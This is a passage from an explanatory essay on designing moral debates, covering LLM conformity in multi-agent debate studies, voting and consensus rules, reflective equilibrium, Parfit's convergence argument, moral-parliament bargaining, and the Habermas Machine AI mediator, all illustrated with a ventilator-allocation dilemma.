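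The researchers call γ₁ and γ₂ conformity, but the equation counts only the earlier speakers' verdicts, and those speakers also gave reasons. A model persuaded by those reasons would produce the same estimates. The best evidence against persuasion is that GPT-4.1 read the same kind of reasons in the simultaneous debates and rarely changed its verdict.

### When the reasons grow alike

If B switches to A's verdict, the organiser might check whether B now gives A's reasons too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did something similar across all their debates. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication, and empathy and understanding. The researchers then measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of shared values by the number of different values across both. Two lists of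 five with three values in common contain seven different values, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

Explanations were more alike when the models agreed on the verdict (average similarity of 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the pair) than when they disagreed (0.27 to 0.32). In debates between Claude and Gemini that began in disagreement, average similarity rose from 0.268 to 0.431 when the two reached agreement, but only from 0.269 to 0.305 when they didn't. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. The researchers treat such borrowed values as a rough sign of which values were convincing.

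This doesn't show persuasion, because a debater can copy reasons as well as verdicts. A model that has switched must justify its new verdict, and it can take a justification from the message it has just read.

Models that agreed without any exchange had values at least as similar as those of models that agreed after arguing. In all three pairs, average similarity was slightly higher across all agreeing rounds than at the end of debates that had begun with disagreement (0.484 against 0.453 for Claude and GPT-4.1). Most of those agreeing rounds were first rounds, in which neither model had seen the other's answer. The rise in similarity during debate may therefore only reflect that the models now had the same verdict to defend.

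Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they instructed the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, GPT-4.1 cited that value in 49% of its messages to Claude, up from 26%, but the debates lasted about as long and the models revised their verdicts about as often. The values a model cites can evidently change a good deal without much effect on how it reaches a verdict.

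The labels are also rough. When one of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, the similarity to Gemini's labels was only 0.53. Averages over hundreds of debates can still be useful with that much noise, but a similarity score for a single debate between A and B would be very unreliable.

### What the instructions change

Removing the lines about correctness and consensus from the instructions did not change how often the models revised their verdicts. The researchers then tried two replacements in the simultaneous debates. A "balanced" version made consensus as important as correctness, and an "adversarial" version made convincing the opponent the priority. The table shows the share of dilemmas that ended without agreement.

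| Pair | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

All three models changed their verdicts more often under the balanced instructions. GPT-4.1 showed the largest increase but remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not become more common, but their figures support this only for the pair of Claude and Gemini. In both pairs that included GPT-4.1, a smaller share of debates ended in disagreement, and in the pair with Gemini that share fell by more than half. Asking for consensus can produce more of it without giving the organiser any reason to think that the arguments were better.

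Telling a model that it is in a debate may affect its verdict. When Gemini judged the dilemmas alone, under somewhat different instructions, it blamed both parties in about 25% of them. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had seen any other answer, it did so in 6% to 7%. Its verdicts in the two settings matched on only 54% of dilemmas, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. An organiser who records starting verdicts under one set of instructions and runs the debate under another may therefore see changes that no debater caused.

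The researchers warn that their models are outdated and that the findings may not apply to newer ones, which reason before they answer. They also ran each debate only once. The study by Qian used newer debaters, including three versions of GPT-5.6, and these seldom gave up their first answers. Instructions changed their tone far more than their positions. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to challenge each other. Yet in two-member debates, the models switched answers in about 4% to 5% of turns. A judge who relies on how agreeable the replies sound will overestimate how much the debaters have changed their positions.

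### What each debater can see

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, personas held their positions better when they could reread their own earlier turns. *Silent Dissent* (2026) also found that how readily models join a majority depends on what they see of their own earlier answers. Hiding those answers removes one reason for a debater to stick with them, but a debater that can't see what it said can't explain why it changed its mind, so it is better to leave the answers visible in a debate about reasons.

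Letting debaters exchange reasons but not verdicts, the reverse of stance-only exposure, may not prevent conformity. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Voting or Consensus?* with copies of the small model Llama 3 8B, on factual questions that need several steps of reasoning. The debaters' answers became more alike, and accuracy fell by 6.4%. In a moral debate, B could probably guess A's verdict from A's reasons anyway, for example if A argues that 40 years of life matter more than 10.

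They also asked models whether they accepted a group's final answer, with and without the discussion that led to it. On the same questions, showing the discussion cut the rate of objections by 60%. The discussion may have contained good reasons to accept the answer, but objections rarely improved the result, whether or not the models had seen the discussion. An organiser who wants a fresh opinion on A and B's joint verdict should ask one reviewer who has read the debate and another who has read only the case and the verdict.

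### How many rounds

Models change their answers most when they first see one another's. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of models judged 291 candidate solutions. Before any discussion, 39.5% of the panels were unanimous, rising to 95.2% after one round of debate and 99.3% after three. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups for twelve rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% ended unanimous if they debated, compared with about 36% if the models reconsidered their answers alone. When groups agreed on a wrong answer, it most often came from the side that was largest at the start.

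More rounds don't reliably improve the answers either. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, and it declined slightly when Kaesberg and colleagues increased the discussion from one round to ten. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, about 96% of first-round agreements survived to round five, but going beyond two rounds pushed the remaining unclear cases toward wrong agreement. All these tasks have correct answers. A moral debate might need more rounds, because a debater who learns in round 2 that the dispute is about weight rather than facts needs another round to respond to that. Even so, ten rounds are hard to justify on this evidence.

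The rule for ending a debate also affects how often the debaters agree. If A and B have no settled views and each picks one of two verdicts at random every round, they will match half the time in each round. A debate that stops at the first match will therefore end in agreement within four rounds 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates stopped at the first match, so some of their later agreements may be due to chance. A fixed number of rounds avoids this problem because the debaters have to keep agreeing after they first match.

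### Ending with a vote or with unanimity

A debate can end when enough debaters agree or when they vote. The organiser should define the rule precisely, since Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) notes that papers don't always mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting". With only A and B, a majority requires both of them and a vote is either unanimous or tied, so the organiser mainly has to decide whether they may end in disagreement.

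Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven rules for groups of three models. Three of the rules ended the discussion once more than half, more than 66%, or all of the debaters agreed. The other four called a vote after three rounds:

- Simple voting: each debater picks one answer.
- Ranked voting: each puts the answers in order.
- Cumulative voting: each divides up to 25 points among the answers.
- Approval voting: each supports as many answers as it likes.

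With Llama 3 8B, consensus rules scored 1 to 5 points higher than voting on knowledge tests, while voting scored higher on two of three reasoning tests. The largest gap was on a set of murder mysteries, where voting averaged 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. With the larger Llama 3 70B, that gap nearly disappeared (59.6% against 60.9%), apparently because the small model hadn't followed its instructions under the consensus rules. Voting kept a lead of about 13 points on only one test, which asked questions about a passage of text.

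There are two other reasons to be cautious about the experiment. The rules also differed in how much discussion they allowed, since the voting groups had to talk for three rounds while most consensus groups stopped after one or two. And in a group of three, two debaters (67%) are enough to satisfy both the "more than half" and "more than 66%" rules, so the two rules should work identically. Their scores still differed by nearly 4 points on some tests, which suggests that chance accounts for differences of that size.

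None of this shows which rule suits a moral debate, because every task used to score the rules had a correct answer. But one problem with approval voting may carry over. The small models approved so many answers that 59% of discussions on one knowledge test ended without a decision. Models asked which ventilator rules are acceptable may likewise approve all of them.

In moral debates, it is better to choose between unanimity and voting by the pressure each puts on dissenters. If a debate can end only in unanimity, the last person who still disagrees is holding everyone up, which gives them a reason to give in that has nothing to do with the arguments. A vote lets them keep their view, though the majority can then ignore it. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, has the group seek unanimity first and accept a supermajority only at the time limit. This prevents deadlock, but the pressure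 to agree remains until then.

### A recommended default

For a debate meant to find out whether arguments change minds, the following is a reasonable starting point:

1. Each debater writes a verdict and reasons before seeing anyone else's, under the same instructions that will apply throughout. These put the best-supported verdict first and say that the debate may end in disagreement.
2. The organiser sends each debater all the others' answers at once, and everyone answers again. Debaters can still see their own earlier answers, and the order of the others' answers changes from round to round.
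3. The debaters complete two such exchanges, even if their verdicts match after the first.
4. Each debater gives a final verdict separately (by secret ballot, if they are people), and the organiser reports the full split.

There is also some evidence from tasks with correct answers that models should answer independently first. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every model draft its own solution before the discussion, accuracy rose by 3.3% on average. When the models also stopped conversing and saw only each other's solutions from the previous round, it rose by 7.4%.

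With two models, this default always takes eight answers, while a sequential debate can end after two. It is also slower and less natural for people, who are used to replying to what they have just heard. If people have to speak in turn, the organiser can at least collect written verdicts first and change who opens each round. With models, the organiser can run a sequential debate in both orders. If model B gives way only when model A speaks first, the order helped to produce the agreement.

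Simultaneous answers can also leave debaters as far apart as before, even when both change their positions. A may switch to drawing lots in the same round that B switches to treating the younger patient. Frequent changes of verdict don't guarantee agreement either. In the Reddit debates, the small model Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdicts more than any other model and also failed to reach agreement most often, in 28% to 31% of dilemmas. An ethics committee that needs a decision by the evening should settle in advance what happens if the debate ends in deadlock, such as a majority vote or a joint proposal from a mediator.

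The most serious drawback is that debaters who have committed themselves in writing may stick to a verdict even after hearing a good argument against it, as GPT-4.1 may have done. The default makes false agreement less likely, but it will also miss some real persuasion, so if B keeps its verdict, that doesn't show that A's arguments were weak.

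## Arguments that can bring opposed moral positions together

Once the rules are in place, A and B should begin with the facts, then test and refine their principles, and bargain only if argument fails. People who expect to trade concessions have a reason to overstate their demands, so bargaining early makes it harder to learn what they really think.

### Settling the facts

A and B should list the factual claims that either verdict depends on and agree on what would settle each one before anyone looks up the answer. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin calls an argument "normal" when the parties share many beliefs and preferences and a way of resolving disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust the record book. A and B could similarly check the hospital's records of how long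 past patients lived.

One of B's reasons for drawing lots was that doctors' forecasts are often wrong. Suppose that in 25% of similar recorded cases, doctors ranked the two patients the wrong way round. Treating the younger patient, who has the better forecast, would then yield 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5 years on average, while an even lottery would yield 25. Since treating the younger patient yields more years even with forecasts this poor, their unreliability doesn't justify a lottery. B can still defend one by appealing to the patients' equal claims, but the two debaters can stop arguing about forecasts.

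If a fact changes B's verdict, A and B then agree on the verdict, but perhaps on nothing else. The record should show that B said beforehand which finding would matter, that the finding was then reported, and that B changed verdict afterwards.

### Testing each principle on parallel cases

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described the main method for testing moral principles. A person starts with considered judgements, which are moral judgements made confidently and in conditions that favour clear thinking, and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person may revise either one. Rawls called the state in which they fit reflective equilibrium. He later distinguished a "wide" version, in which the person also considers rival principles, which a debate can supply, and the arguments for them.

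To apply the method, the organiser gives both debaters cases that resemble the original in some ways but not others:

| Case | If A's rule is "save the most years" | If B's rule is "equal claims, so draw lots" |
|---|---|---|
| One patient would gain 40 years, the other 4 months | Treat the first | Draw lots |
| Two patients are the same age, but a disability limits one to 10 more years and the other would gain 40 | Treat the patient without the disability | Draw lots |
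| The ventilator can save one patient for 40 years or, used in turn, two patients for 15 years each | Treat the one, and let two die | Draw lots |
| Both would gain 40 years, but treatment works 90% of the time for one and 10% for the other | Treat the patient with the better chance | Draw lots |

B has said that a difference between 40 years and 4 months would be decisive, so B's rule is too strong as stated. If B would also treat the patient with the 90% chance, A can ask why the likelihood of a benefit should count when its size doesn't. B can ask A about the patient with a disability, or about letting two people die to save one.

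Such questions can expose an inconsistency, but A could logically remove it either by giving up the rule or by accepting that two people should die. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, and two debaters may well move further apart as they become more consistent.

The method also puts some social pressure on debaters. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* notes that people expect moral judgements to be stable and are likely to criticise someone who changes theirs without a good reason. A debater may therefore give up a sound judgement to avoid looking inconsistent. To limit this pressure, the organiser should collect verdicts on the parallel cases privately, before either debater knows how the other will use them, and test both sides on the same number of cases.

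When an argument from a parallel case works, the debaters reach the same verdict and often share a reason for it. A debater gives evidence of this by first judging the parallel case in private, then changing position and citing that case as the reason.

### Adding conditions and exceptions

A principle can survive a counterexample. Fogelin warns against demanding principles without exceptions, since many of our basic principles hold only for the most part. Beauchamp, who wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, describes moral principles as relatively general norms of conduct. Norms that general rarely settle a hard case without more detail.

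B might revise the rule to "draw lots unless one patient would gain more than five times as many years as the other". A might revise theirs to "save the most years if one patient would gain at least twice as many as the other, and otherwise draw lots". They would then agree to draw lots when the ratio is below two, and to treat the patient with more to gain when it is above five. They would still disagree about the original case, where the ratio is four (40 years to 10), but their dispute would be limited to ratios between two and five.

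The organiser should ask for the reason behind each exception. B might say that someone who would gain only four months has less to lose than someone who would gain 40 years, so their claims are no longer equal. A can then ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who would gain 10 years. If B has no answer, B should lower the threshold. If B can say only that five "feels right", the number may still reflect a sincere judgement, but A has no reasoning to challenge.

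A debater can also invent an exception to fit the case at hand, and a fluent language model can do this for almost any case. The record should therefore contain the rule's old and new wording, the case that prompted the change, and the debater's verdicts on fresh cases chosen by someone else. If those verdicts follow the new rule, the debater has probably adopted it. The debaters then agree on a rule for a certain range of cases, while each keeps their main principle.

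### How often moral arguments change minds

Consistency tests and proposed exceptions work only if arguments can change what people think. *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with two-option moral dilemmas. Participants chose an option, then read reasons for it, for the other option, or for both. Those who read only opposing reasons were more likely to change their decision than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were small. *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions* (Ahmadi, 2019) reached a similarly negative conclusion. Reading a list of reasons is a weaker test than a debate, though, because no one answers the reader's objections.

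People can change their moral judgements without hearing an opponent. Rehren (2020) compared people's answers to the same moral questions at different times and found differences that a change of mind in light of reasons could not easily explain. Thinking about one's own reasons may also change one's judgements. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. An organiser who asks for reasons only at the end of the debate may therefore mistake the effect of reflection for the effect of the opponent's argument.

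The best evidence that moral teaching can change behaviour comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020). The researchers divided students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside into two groups, though not entirely at random. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an 11-minute advocacy film. The other group did the same kind of work on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

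| Measure | Meat ethics group | Charity group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Campus purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| The same purchases, after | 45% | 52% |
| Vegetarian or vegan purchases with a free $10 voucher | 10% | 10% |

The opinions come from 1,032 questionnaires and the purchases from the receipts of 495 students. Only a third of students redeemed their vouchers, so the lack of a difference in the voucher results is weak evidence against an effect. The receipts suggest that many students bought slightly less meat, since the researchers found only one who seemed to have turned vegetarian.

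It is less clear that the argument caused the change. All the assistants who taught meat ethics were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the assistant. Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly (a correlation of −0.13, where 0 means no relationship). The film can't explain the whole difference in opinion between the groups, because among students who did not watch it, 38% of the meat group agreed, compared with 27% of the charity group.

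Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment to address some of these problems. Only half the discussion groups watched the film, and not all the assistants were vegetarians. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between the film and no-film groups. Students again bought less meat, although the researchers had receipts from only 113 of them. These results make it more likely that the reading and discussion had an effect of their own, but they don't separate the effect of the arguments from the influence of classmates.

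The result may not carry over to other topics. In the 2020 experiment, students who had studied an argument against spending on luxuries were slightly less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because they thought students' views on it were unstable, and because most philosophers who write about it lean the same way. Neither is true of the ventilator case. Even on meat, the share of students who condemned factory farming's products was only 14 to 17 percentage points higher with instruction than without it in both experiments, so if most debaters switch after one exchange of arguments about ventilators, the organiser should look for causes other than the arguments.

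### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Many debaters will keep their principles, but they can still agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without offering a larger theory than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens with John Stuart Mill's observation that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

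Suppose someone proposes that when two patients have equal chances of survival and one is at least 25 years younger, the hospital should treat the younger. A can accept this because it usually saves more years of life. B can accept it if they are persuaded by the "fair innings" argument, which favors the younger patient because the older one has already had more years.

The organiser can find the limits of the agreement by looking for a case in which the two reasons conflict. For example, a patient of 30 might have an illness that will leave them only 5 more years, while a patient of 60 would gain 15. The proposed rule favours the patient of 30, and so does B's new reason, but A's reason favours the patient of 60. A and B should decide whether to keep the rule for such cases before the hospital has to apply it.

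*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also discusses people who agree on an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires. A and B could both sign a statement that every patient has equal worth. Signing it might help them work together, but they had agreed on that from the start, and it doesn't determine whom to treat.

The best-known example from medical ethics is the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which began work on rules for American medical research in 1974. Albert Jonsen, a member, and Stephen Toulmin, a consultant, report in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the commission's members could agree on practical recommendations but not on the reasons for them. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral understanding rests mainly on clear examples of right and wrong, such as obvious cruelty,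 and that people judge harder cases by comparing them with these examples.

However, the commission did eventually set out the general principles on which its recommendations rested, in the Belmont Report, according to a National Academies chapter on public moral discourse. Its members may have reached the recommendations first and the principles later, or endorsed principles broad enough for each to interpret differently. Either way, they wrote rules without settling which moral theory was correct. They also had a mandate to produce recommendations, so the arguments may not have been the only reason they agreed.

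An agreement of this kind can be sincere or merely convenient. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, in which each side, like a state bound by a treaty with a rival, keeps to the terms only while the balance of power makes this prudent. The sides in an overlapping consensus support the terms for moral reasons of their own, and would continue to do so even if they became strong enough to impose the alternative they prefer. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, but his distinction also applies to a hospital committee.

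The organiser can therefore ask A and B, separately, why they accept the rule and whether they would keep it if their own side had the votes to replace it. If they give different moral reasons and both say they would keep it, that is good evidence of an overlapping consensus. If A says no, the rule is a truce.

### Arguing that the theories themselves converge

Derek Parfit tried to show that the theories behind such disputes agree. In *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* (2011), he argues that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the mountain on different sides". Kantians, roughly, judge acts by principles that everyone could will. The consequentialists he has in mind are rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

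His argument uses the idea of a "sufficient" reason. Someone has sufficient reason to choose an option if no stronger reasons count against it, so they may have sufficient reason for each of two incompatible options. In outline, it runs:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. This is Parfit's revision of Kant.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
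3. There are principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit calls them "optimific".
4. Everyone's strongest impartial reasons (those that don't depend on who they are) favour these principles.
5. No one has other reasons, such as concern for their own life, that decisively outweigh the impartial ones.
6. So everyone has sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles.
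7. There are no significantly different principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
8. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles, which is what rule consequentialists believe.

To bring in Scanlon's contractualism, Parfit argues that if only one set of principles is rational for everyone to choose, then every alternative is open to a strong objection from someone, and no one can reasonably reject that set. *Climbing the mountain* (Parfit, 2006), an early draft of the book, combines the three tests into what Parfit calls the Triple Theory. On this theory, an act is wrong just when it is disallowed by a principle that is optimific, that is the only one everyone could rationally will, and that no one could reasonably reject.

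In the ventilator case, suppose that A's rule, "treat the patient who would gain more years", is optimific. The older patient would lose 10 years under this rule. According to premise 5, they still have sufficient reason to choose it because it saves more life overall, although they may also have sufficient reason to choose a lottery. The younger patient doesn't have sufficient reason to choose a lottery, since it is worse both for them and overall. A's rule is therefore the only one that both could rationally choose.

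B can attack premise 5 by denying that a person has sufficient reason to choose a rule that would lead to their own death. B can also accept every premise and deny that A's rule is optimific, because the best outcome may include a fair distribution of chances. A and B could then share Parfit's framework and still disagree about the verdict, because they disagree about what "best" means.

Susan Wolf raises a different objection in "Hiking the Range", a commentary in the second volume. She thinks the Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist traditions identify different values that can conflict, and that Parfit loses some of these values when he revises the theories to fit together. For example, respecting a person's autonomy can mean respecting what they actually choose, and a test of what they *could rationally* choose may leave this out. She also thinks it would be no tragedy if morality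 had no single supreme principle.

Parfit replied that his main aim was to resolve disagreements and that he could accept a morality with several true principles. He thought it would be a tragedy if there were no single true morality, and that unresolved disagreement would give us reason to suspect there isn't one. In a passage quoted in *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion* (Roth-Isigkeit 2016), he argues that if others disagree with us and we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right, we should at least doubt our view.

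This reply explains why convergence would be valuable but doesn't answer Wolf's charge that the revised theories leave something out. B may think equal chances matter in themselves, and B need not accept a version of their own theory that denies this. Even if the theories always led to the same verdicts, their supporters could still disagree about *why* an act is wrong.

Few debates will have time for all this. If A and B do try it, each should mark the premises they accept and derive a verdict from those. A debater who says the theories converge but can't say whether premise 5 is one they accept is probably repeating a famous conclusion without having reasoned their way to it.

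### Disagreements too deep for argument

Fogelin thinks that some disagreements cannot end in reasoned agreement. Arguments work by appealing to beliefs that both sides share, so he infers that argument becomes impossible to the extent that a shared background is missing. He calls a disagreement "deep" if it comes from a clash between framework propositions, the basic commitments that people rely on when they argue about other things. Such disagreements persist even after both sides agree on the facts and correct ordinary mistakes in their reasoning.

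Fogelin's main example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden some who never gained from it. Supporters can grant all this and reply that one *group* has a just claim against another. He sees no way to decide between people who think only individuals have moral claims and people who think groups have them too.

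Stating these commitments openly may not help. Fogelin says that a claim such as "the fetus is a person" often has behind it a system of beliefs, examples and ways of living that support one another. He follows Wittgenstein here, who wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

Philosophers have answered him in several ways:

- Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, argues that common ground can be a product of discussion, so its absence at the start doesn't make argument pointless.
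- Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that two people can also resolve a disagreement rationally by both suspending judgement.
- Wright separates the claim that argument cannot resolve a dispute from the stronger claim that nothing rational can.
- Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could tell that their disagreement is deep.

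Adams's question matters most to an organiser. From the outside, a deep disagreement looks the same as one in which nobody has yet found the right argument, and the only way to tell them apart is to keep trying arguments for a while. Feldman's solution helps less, because even if A and B both suspend judgement, the hospital still has to do something with the ventilator.

The dispute between A and B is probably not deep, since they agree that the difference between 40 years and 4 months is decisive and can argue from that judgment.

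In *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens*, Lambert-Mogliansky and Frérot (2025) suggest that people can also reach agreement by trying out each other's way of thinking. They use mathematics from quantum theory to model people who can view an issue from only one perspective at a time. In their simplest case, two people with opposite opinions have a 3/4 probability of agreeing within two rounds, without any new information.

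This theoretical result depends on a strong assumption. The probability of agreement is highest when the two perspectives are uncorrelated, and in that case a person who looks at the issue from the other side and then from their own is equally likely to end up with either opinion. Two people who chose their opinions by coin toss would also agree within two rounds three times out of four. If real debaters behaved like this, a judge could not distinguish their agreement from reconsideration instability.

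### Bargaining

If A and B still disagree after arguing and the hospital needs a decision, they can look for terms that both prefer to a deadlock. The moral parliament is a helpful model, although philosophers designed it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) introduced it as a rough metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

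Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Majority rule lets a side with seven votes out of ten ignore the other three. With proportional chances, the smaller side could still win, so the larger side has a reason to offer a compromise.

Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that forbids eating pork. She would choose the pork pie if she followed the most likely theory, and linguine with clams if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it, though few rank it first.

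If A and B have one vote each and make no deal, there is a 50% chance that the hospital treats the younger patient outright and a 50% chance that it draws lots. The younger patient's overall chance is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, and the older patient's is 25%. A would prefer a lottery weighted 80 to 20 in the younger patient's favor, since it yields 34 years on average instead of 32.5. But B wants the chances to be as equal as possible, so B should refuse this lottery unless A offers something in return. A could promise, for instance, that the hospital will never take a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. If B cares a lot about this and A only a little, both gain from the trade.

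*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the parliamentary idea with bargaining theory. The best-known bargaining rule, John Nash's, multiplies the sides' gains over what each would get without a deal and picks the plan with the largest product. Suppose each side would score 5 out of 10 without a deal. A plan that scores 9 for A and 6 for B has a product of 4 × 1 = 4, and one that scores 7.5 for both has a product of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so Nash's rule picks the second. If B multiplied all their scores by ten to make the stakes look higher, every product would also be ten times larger and the choice would stay the same. But B could still gain by misreporting how much they prefer one plan to another.

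The organiser still has to decide how many votes each side gets, which is a value judgement. If A had three votes to B's one, the younger patient's chance without a deal would rise to 87.5%. Newberry and Ord suggest telling the imaginary delegates that a lottery will decide and then letting the majority decide, but they admit that real delegates would notice, so the organiser has to hold the lottery honestly. With three or more debaters, majority preferences can also form a cycle. Majorities may prefer treating the younger patient to drawing lots, drawing lots to a committee's choice, and a committee's choice to treating the younger patient. The organiser should put all the options to a single vote, because otherwise the order of the votes could decide the result.

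A successful bargain is a compromise. The organiser should record each offer, what each side received in return, and how each debater privately compares the joint plan with their original verdict. If a debater now ranks the joint plan above their original verdict, the organiser should look back through the debate for the argument that persuaded them.

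## Having a mediator draft a joint proposal

A and B can trade offers directly, or they can leave the writing to a mediator, who usually works in a cycle:

1. Each debater sends the mediator a position and the reasons for it.
2. The mediator drafts a proposal that everyone might accept.
3. Each debater sends back objections.
4. The mediator redrafts the proposal.
5. The debaters vote on it.

In the ventilator case, the first draft might be a lottery that gives the younger patient an 80% chance. B objects that 20% is too little for the older patient, who has an equal claim, and A objects to any plan that lets doctors take the ventilator away later. The mediator changes the chances to 70% and 30% and adds a ban on withdrawal, and both A and B vote yes. The final text would be the same whether the arguments had persuaded them, they had settled for a compromise, or they were tired of objecting.

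In caucus mediation, the mediator meets with each party privately. The parties don't have to disagree with each other face to face, which removes some normative influence. But the mediator gains a good deal of power by deciding which objections get into the next draft.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that made AI mediation widely known. At Google DeepMind, the team built a language-model mediator and tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

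Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, and never spoke to one another. Each had five minutes to write a private opinion, which averaged 65 words. One of the machine's two language models then wrote many candidate statements of the group's common ground, and the other used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The machine combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the winning candidates.

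The participants then ranked these statements themselves, wrote private critiques of the winner, and ranked a new set of statements that took the critiques into account. Finally, they chose between the two winners. The cycle took about 15 minutes per question.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives 32 as an example of the number of candidates, and the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule. The Schulze method compares drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. Suppose a five-member ethics committee ranks three drafts for the ventilator case:

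| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Treat the younger patient | Weighted lottery | Equal lottery |
| 2 | Equal lottery | Weighted lottery | Treat the younger patient |
| 1 | Weighted lottery | Treat the younger patient | Equal lottery |

The weighted lottery beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one member likes it best. The rule also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when a model writes dozens of them. According to the essay, this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

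### How well the drafts did

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Neither statement went through the critique stage. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the machine might not beat an experienced mediator.

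In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people, participants chose the statement revised after their critiques over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. The researchers therefore ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new drafts came from a version of the machine that was given the critiques. Participants ranked those drafts higher, even after the researchers allowed for length. This is good evidence that people prefer a draft that responds to their objections.

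How far anyone changed their mind is less clear. The researchers measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points. Since one person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40, this is roughly one net switch for every five questions discussed. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

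People can endorse a group statement without being persuaded by it. Participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. In 66.6% of cases, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The first and last figures must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases people reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text. The text may have expressed their view better than they had, or it may have been broad enough to include it.

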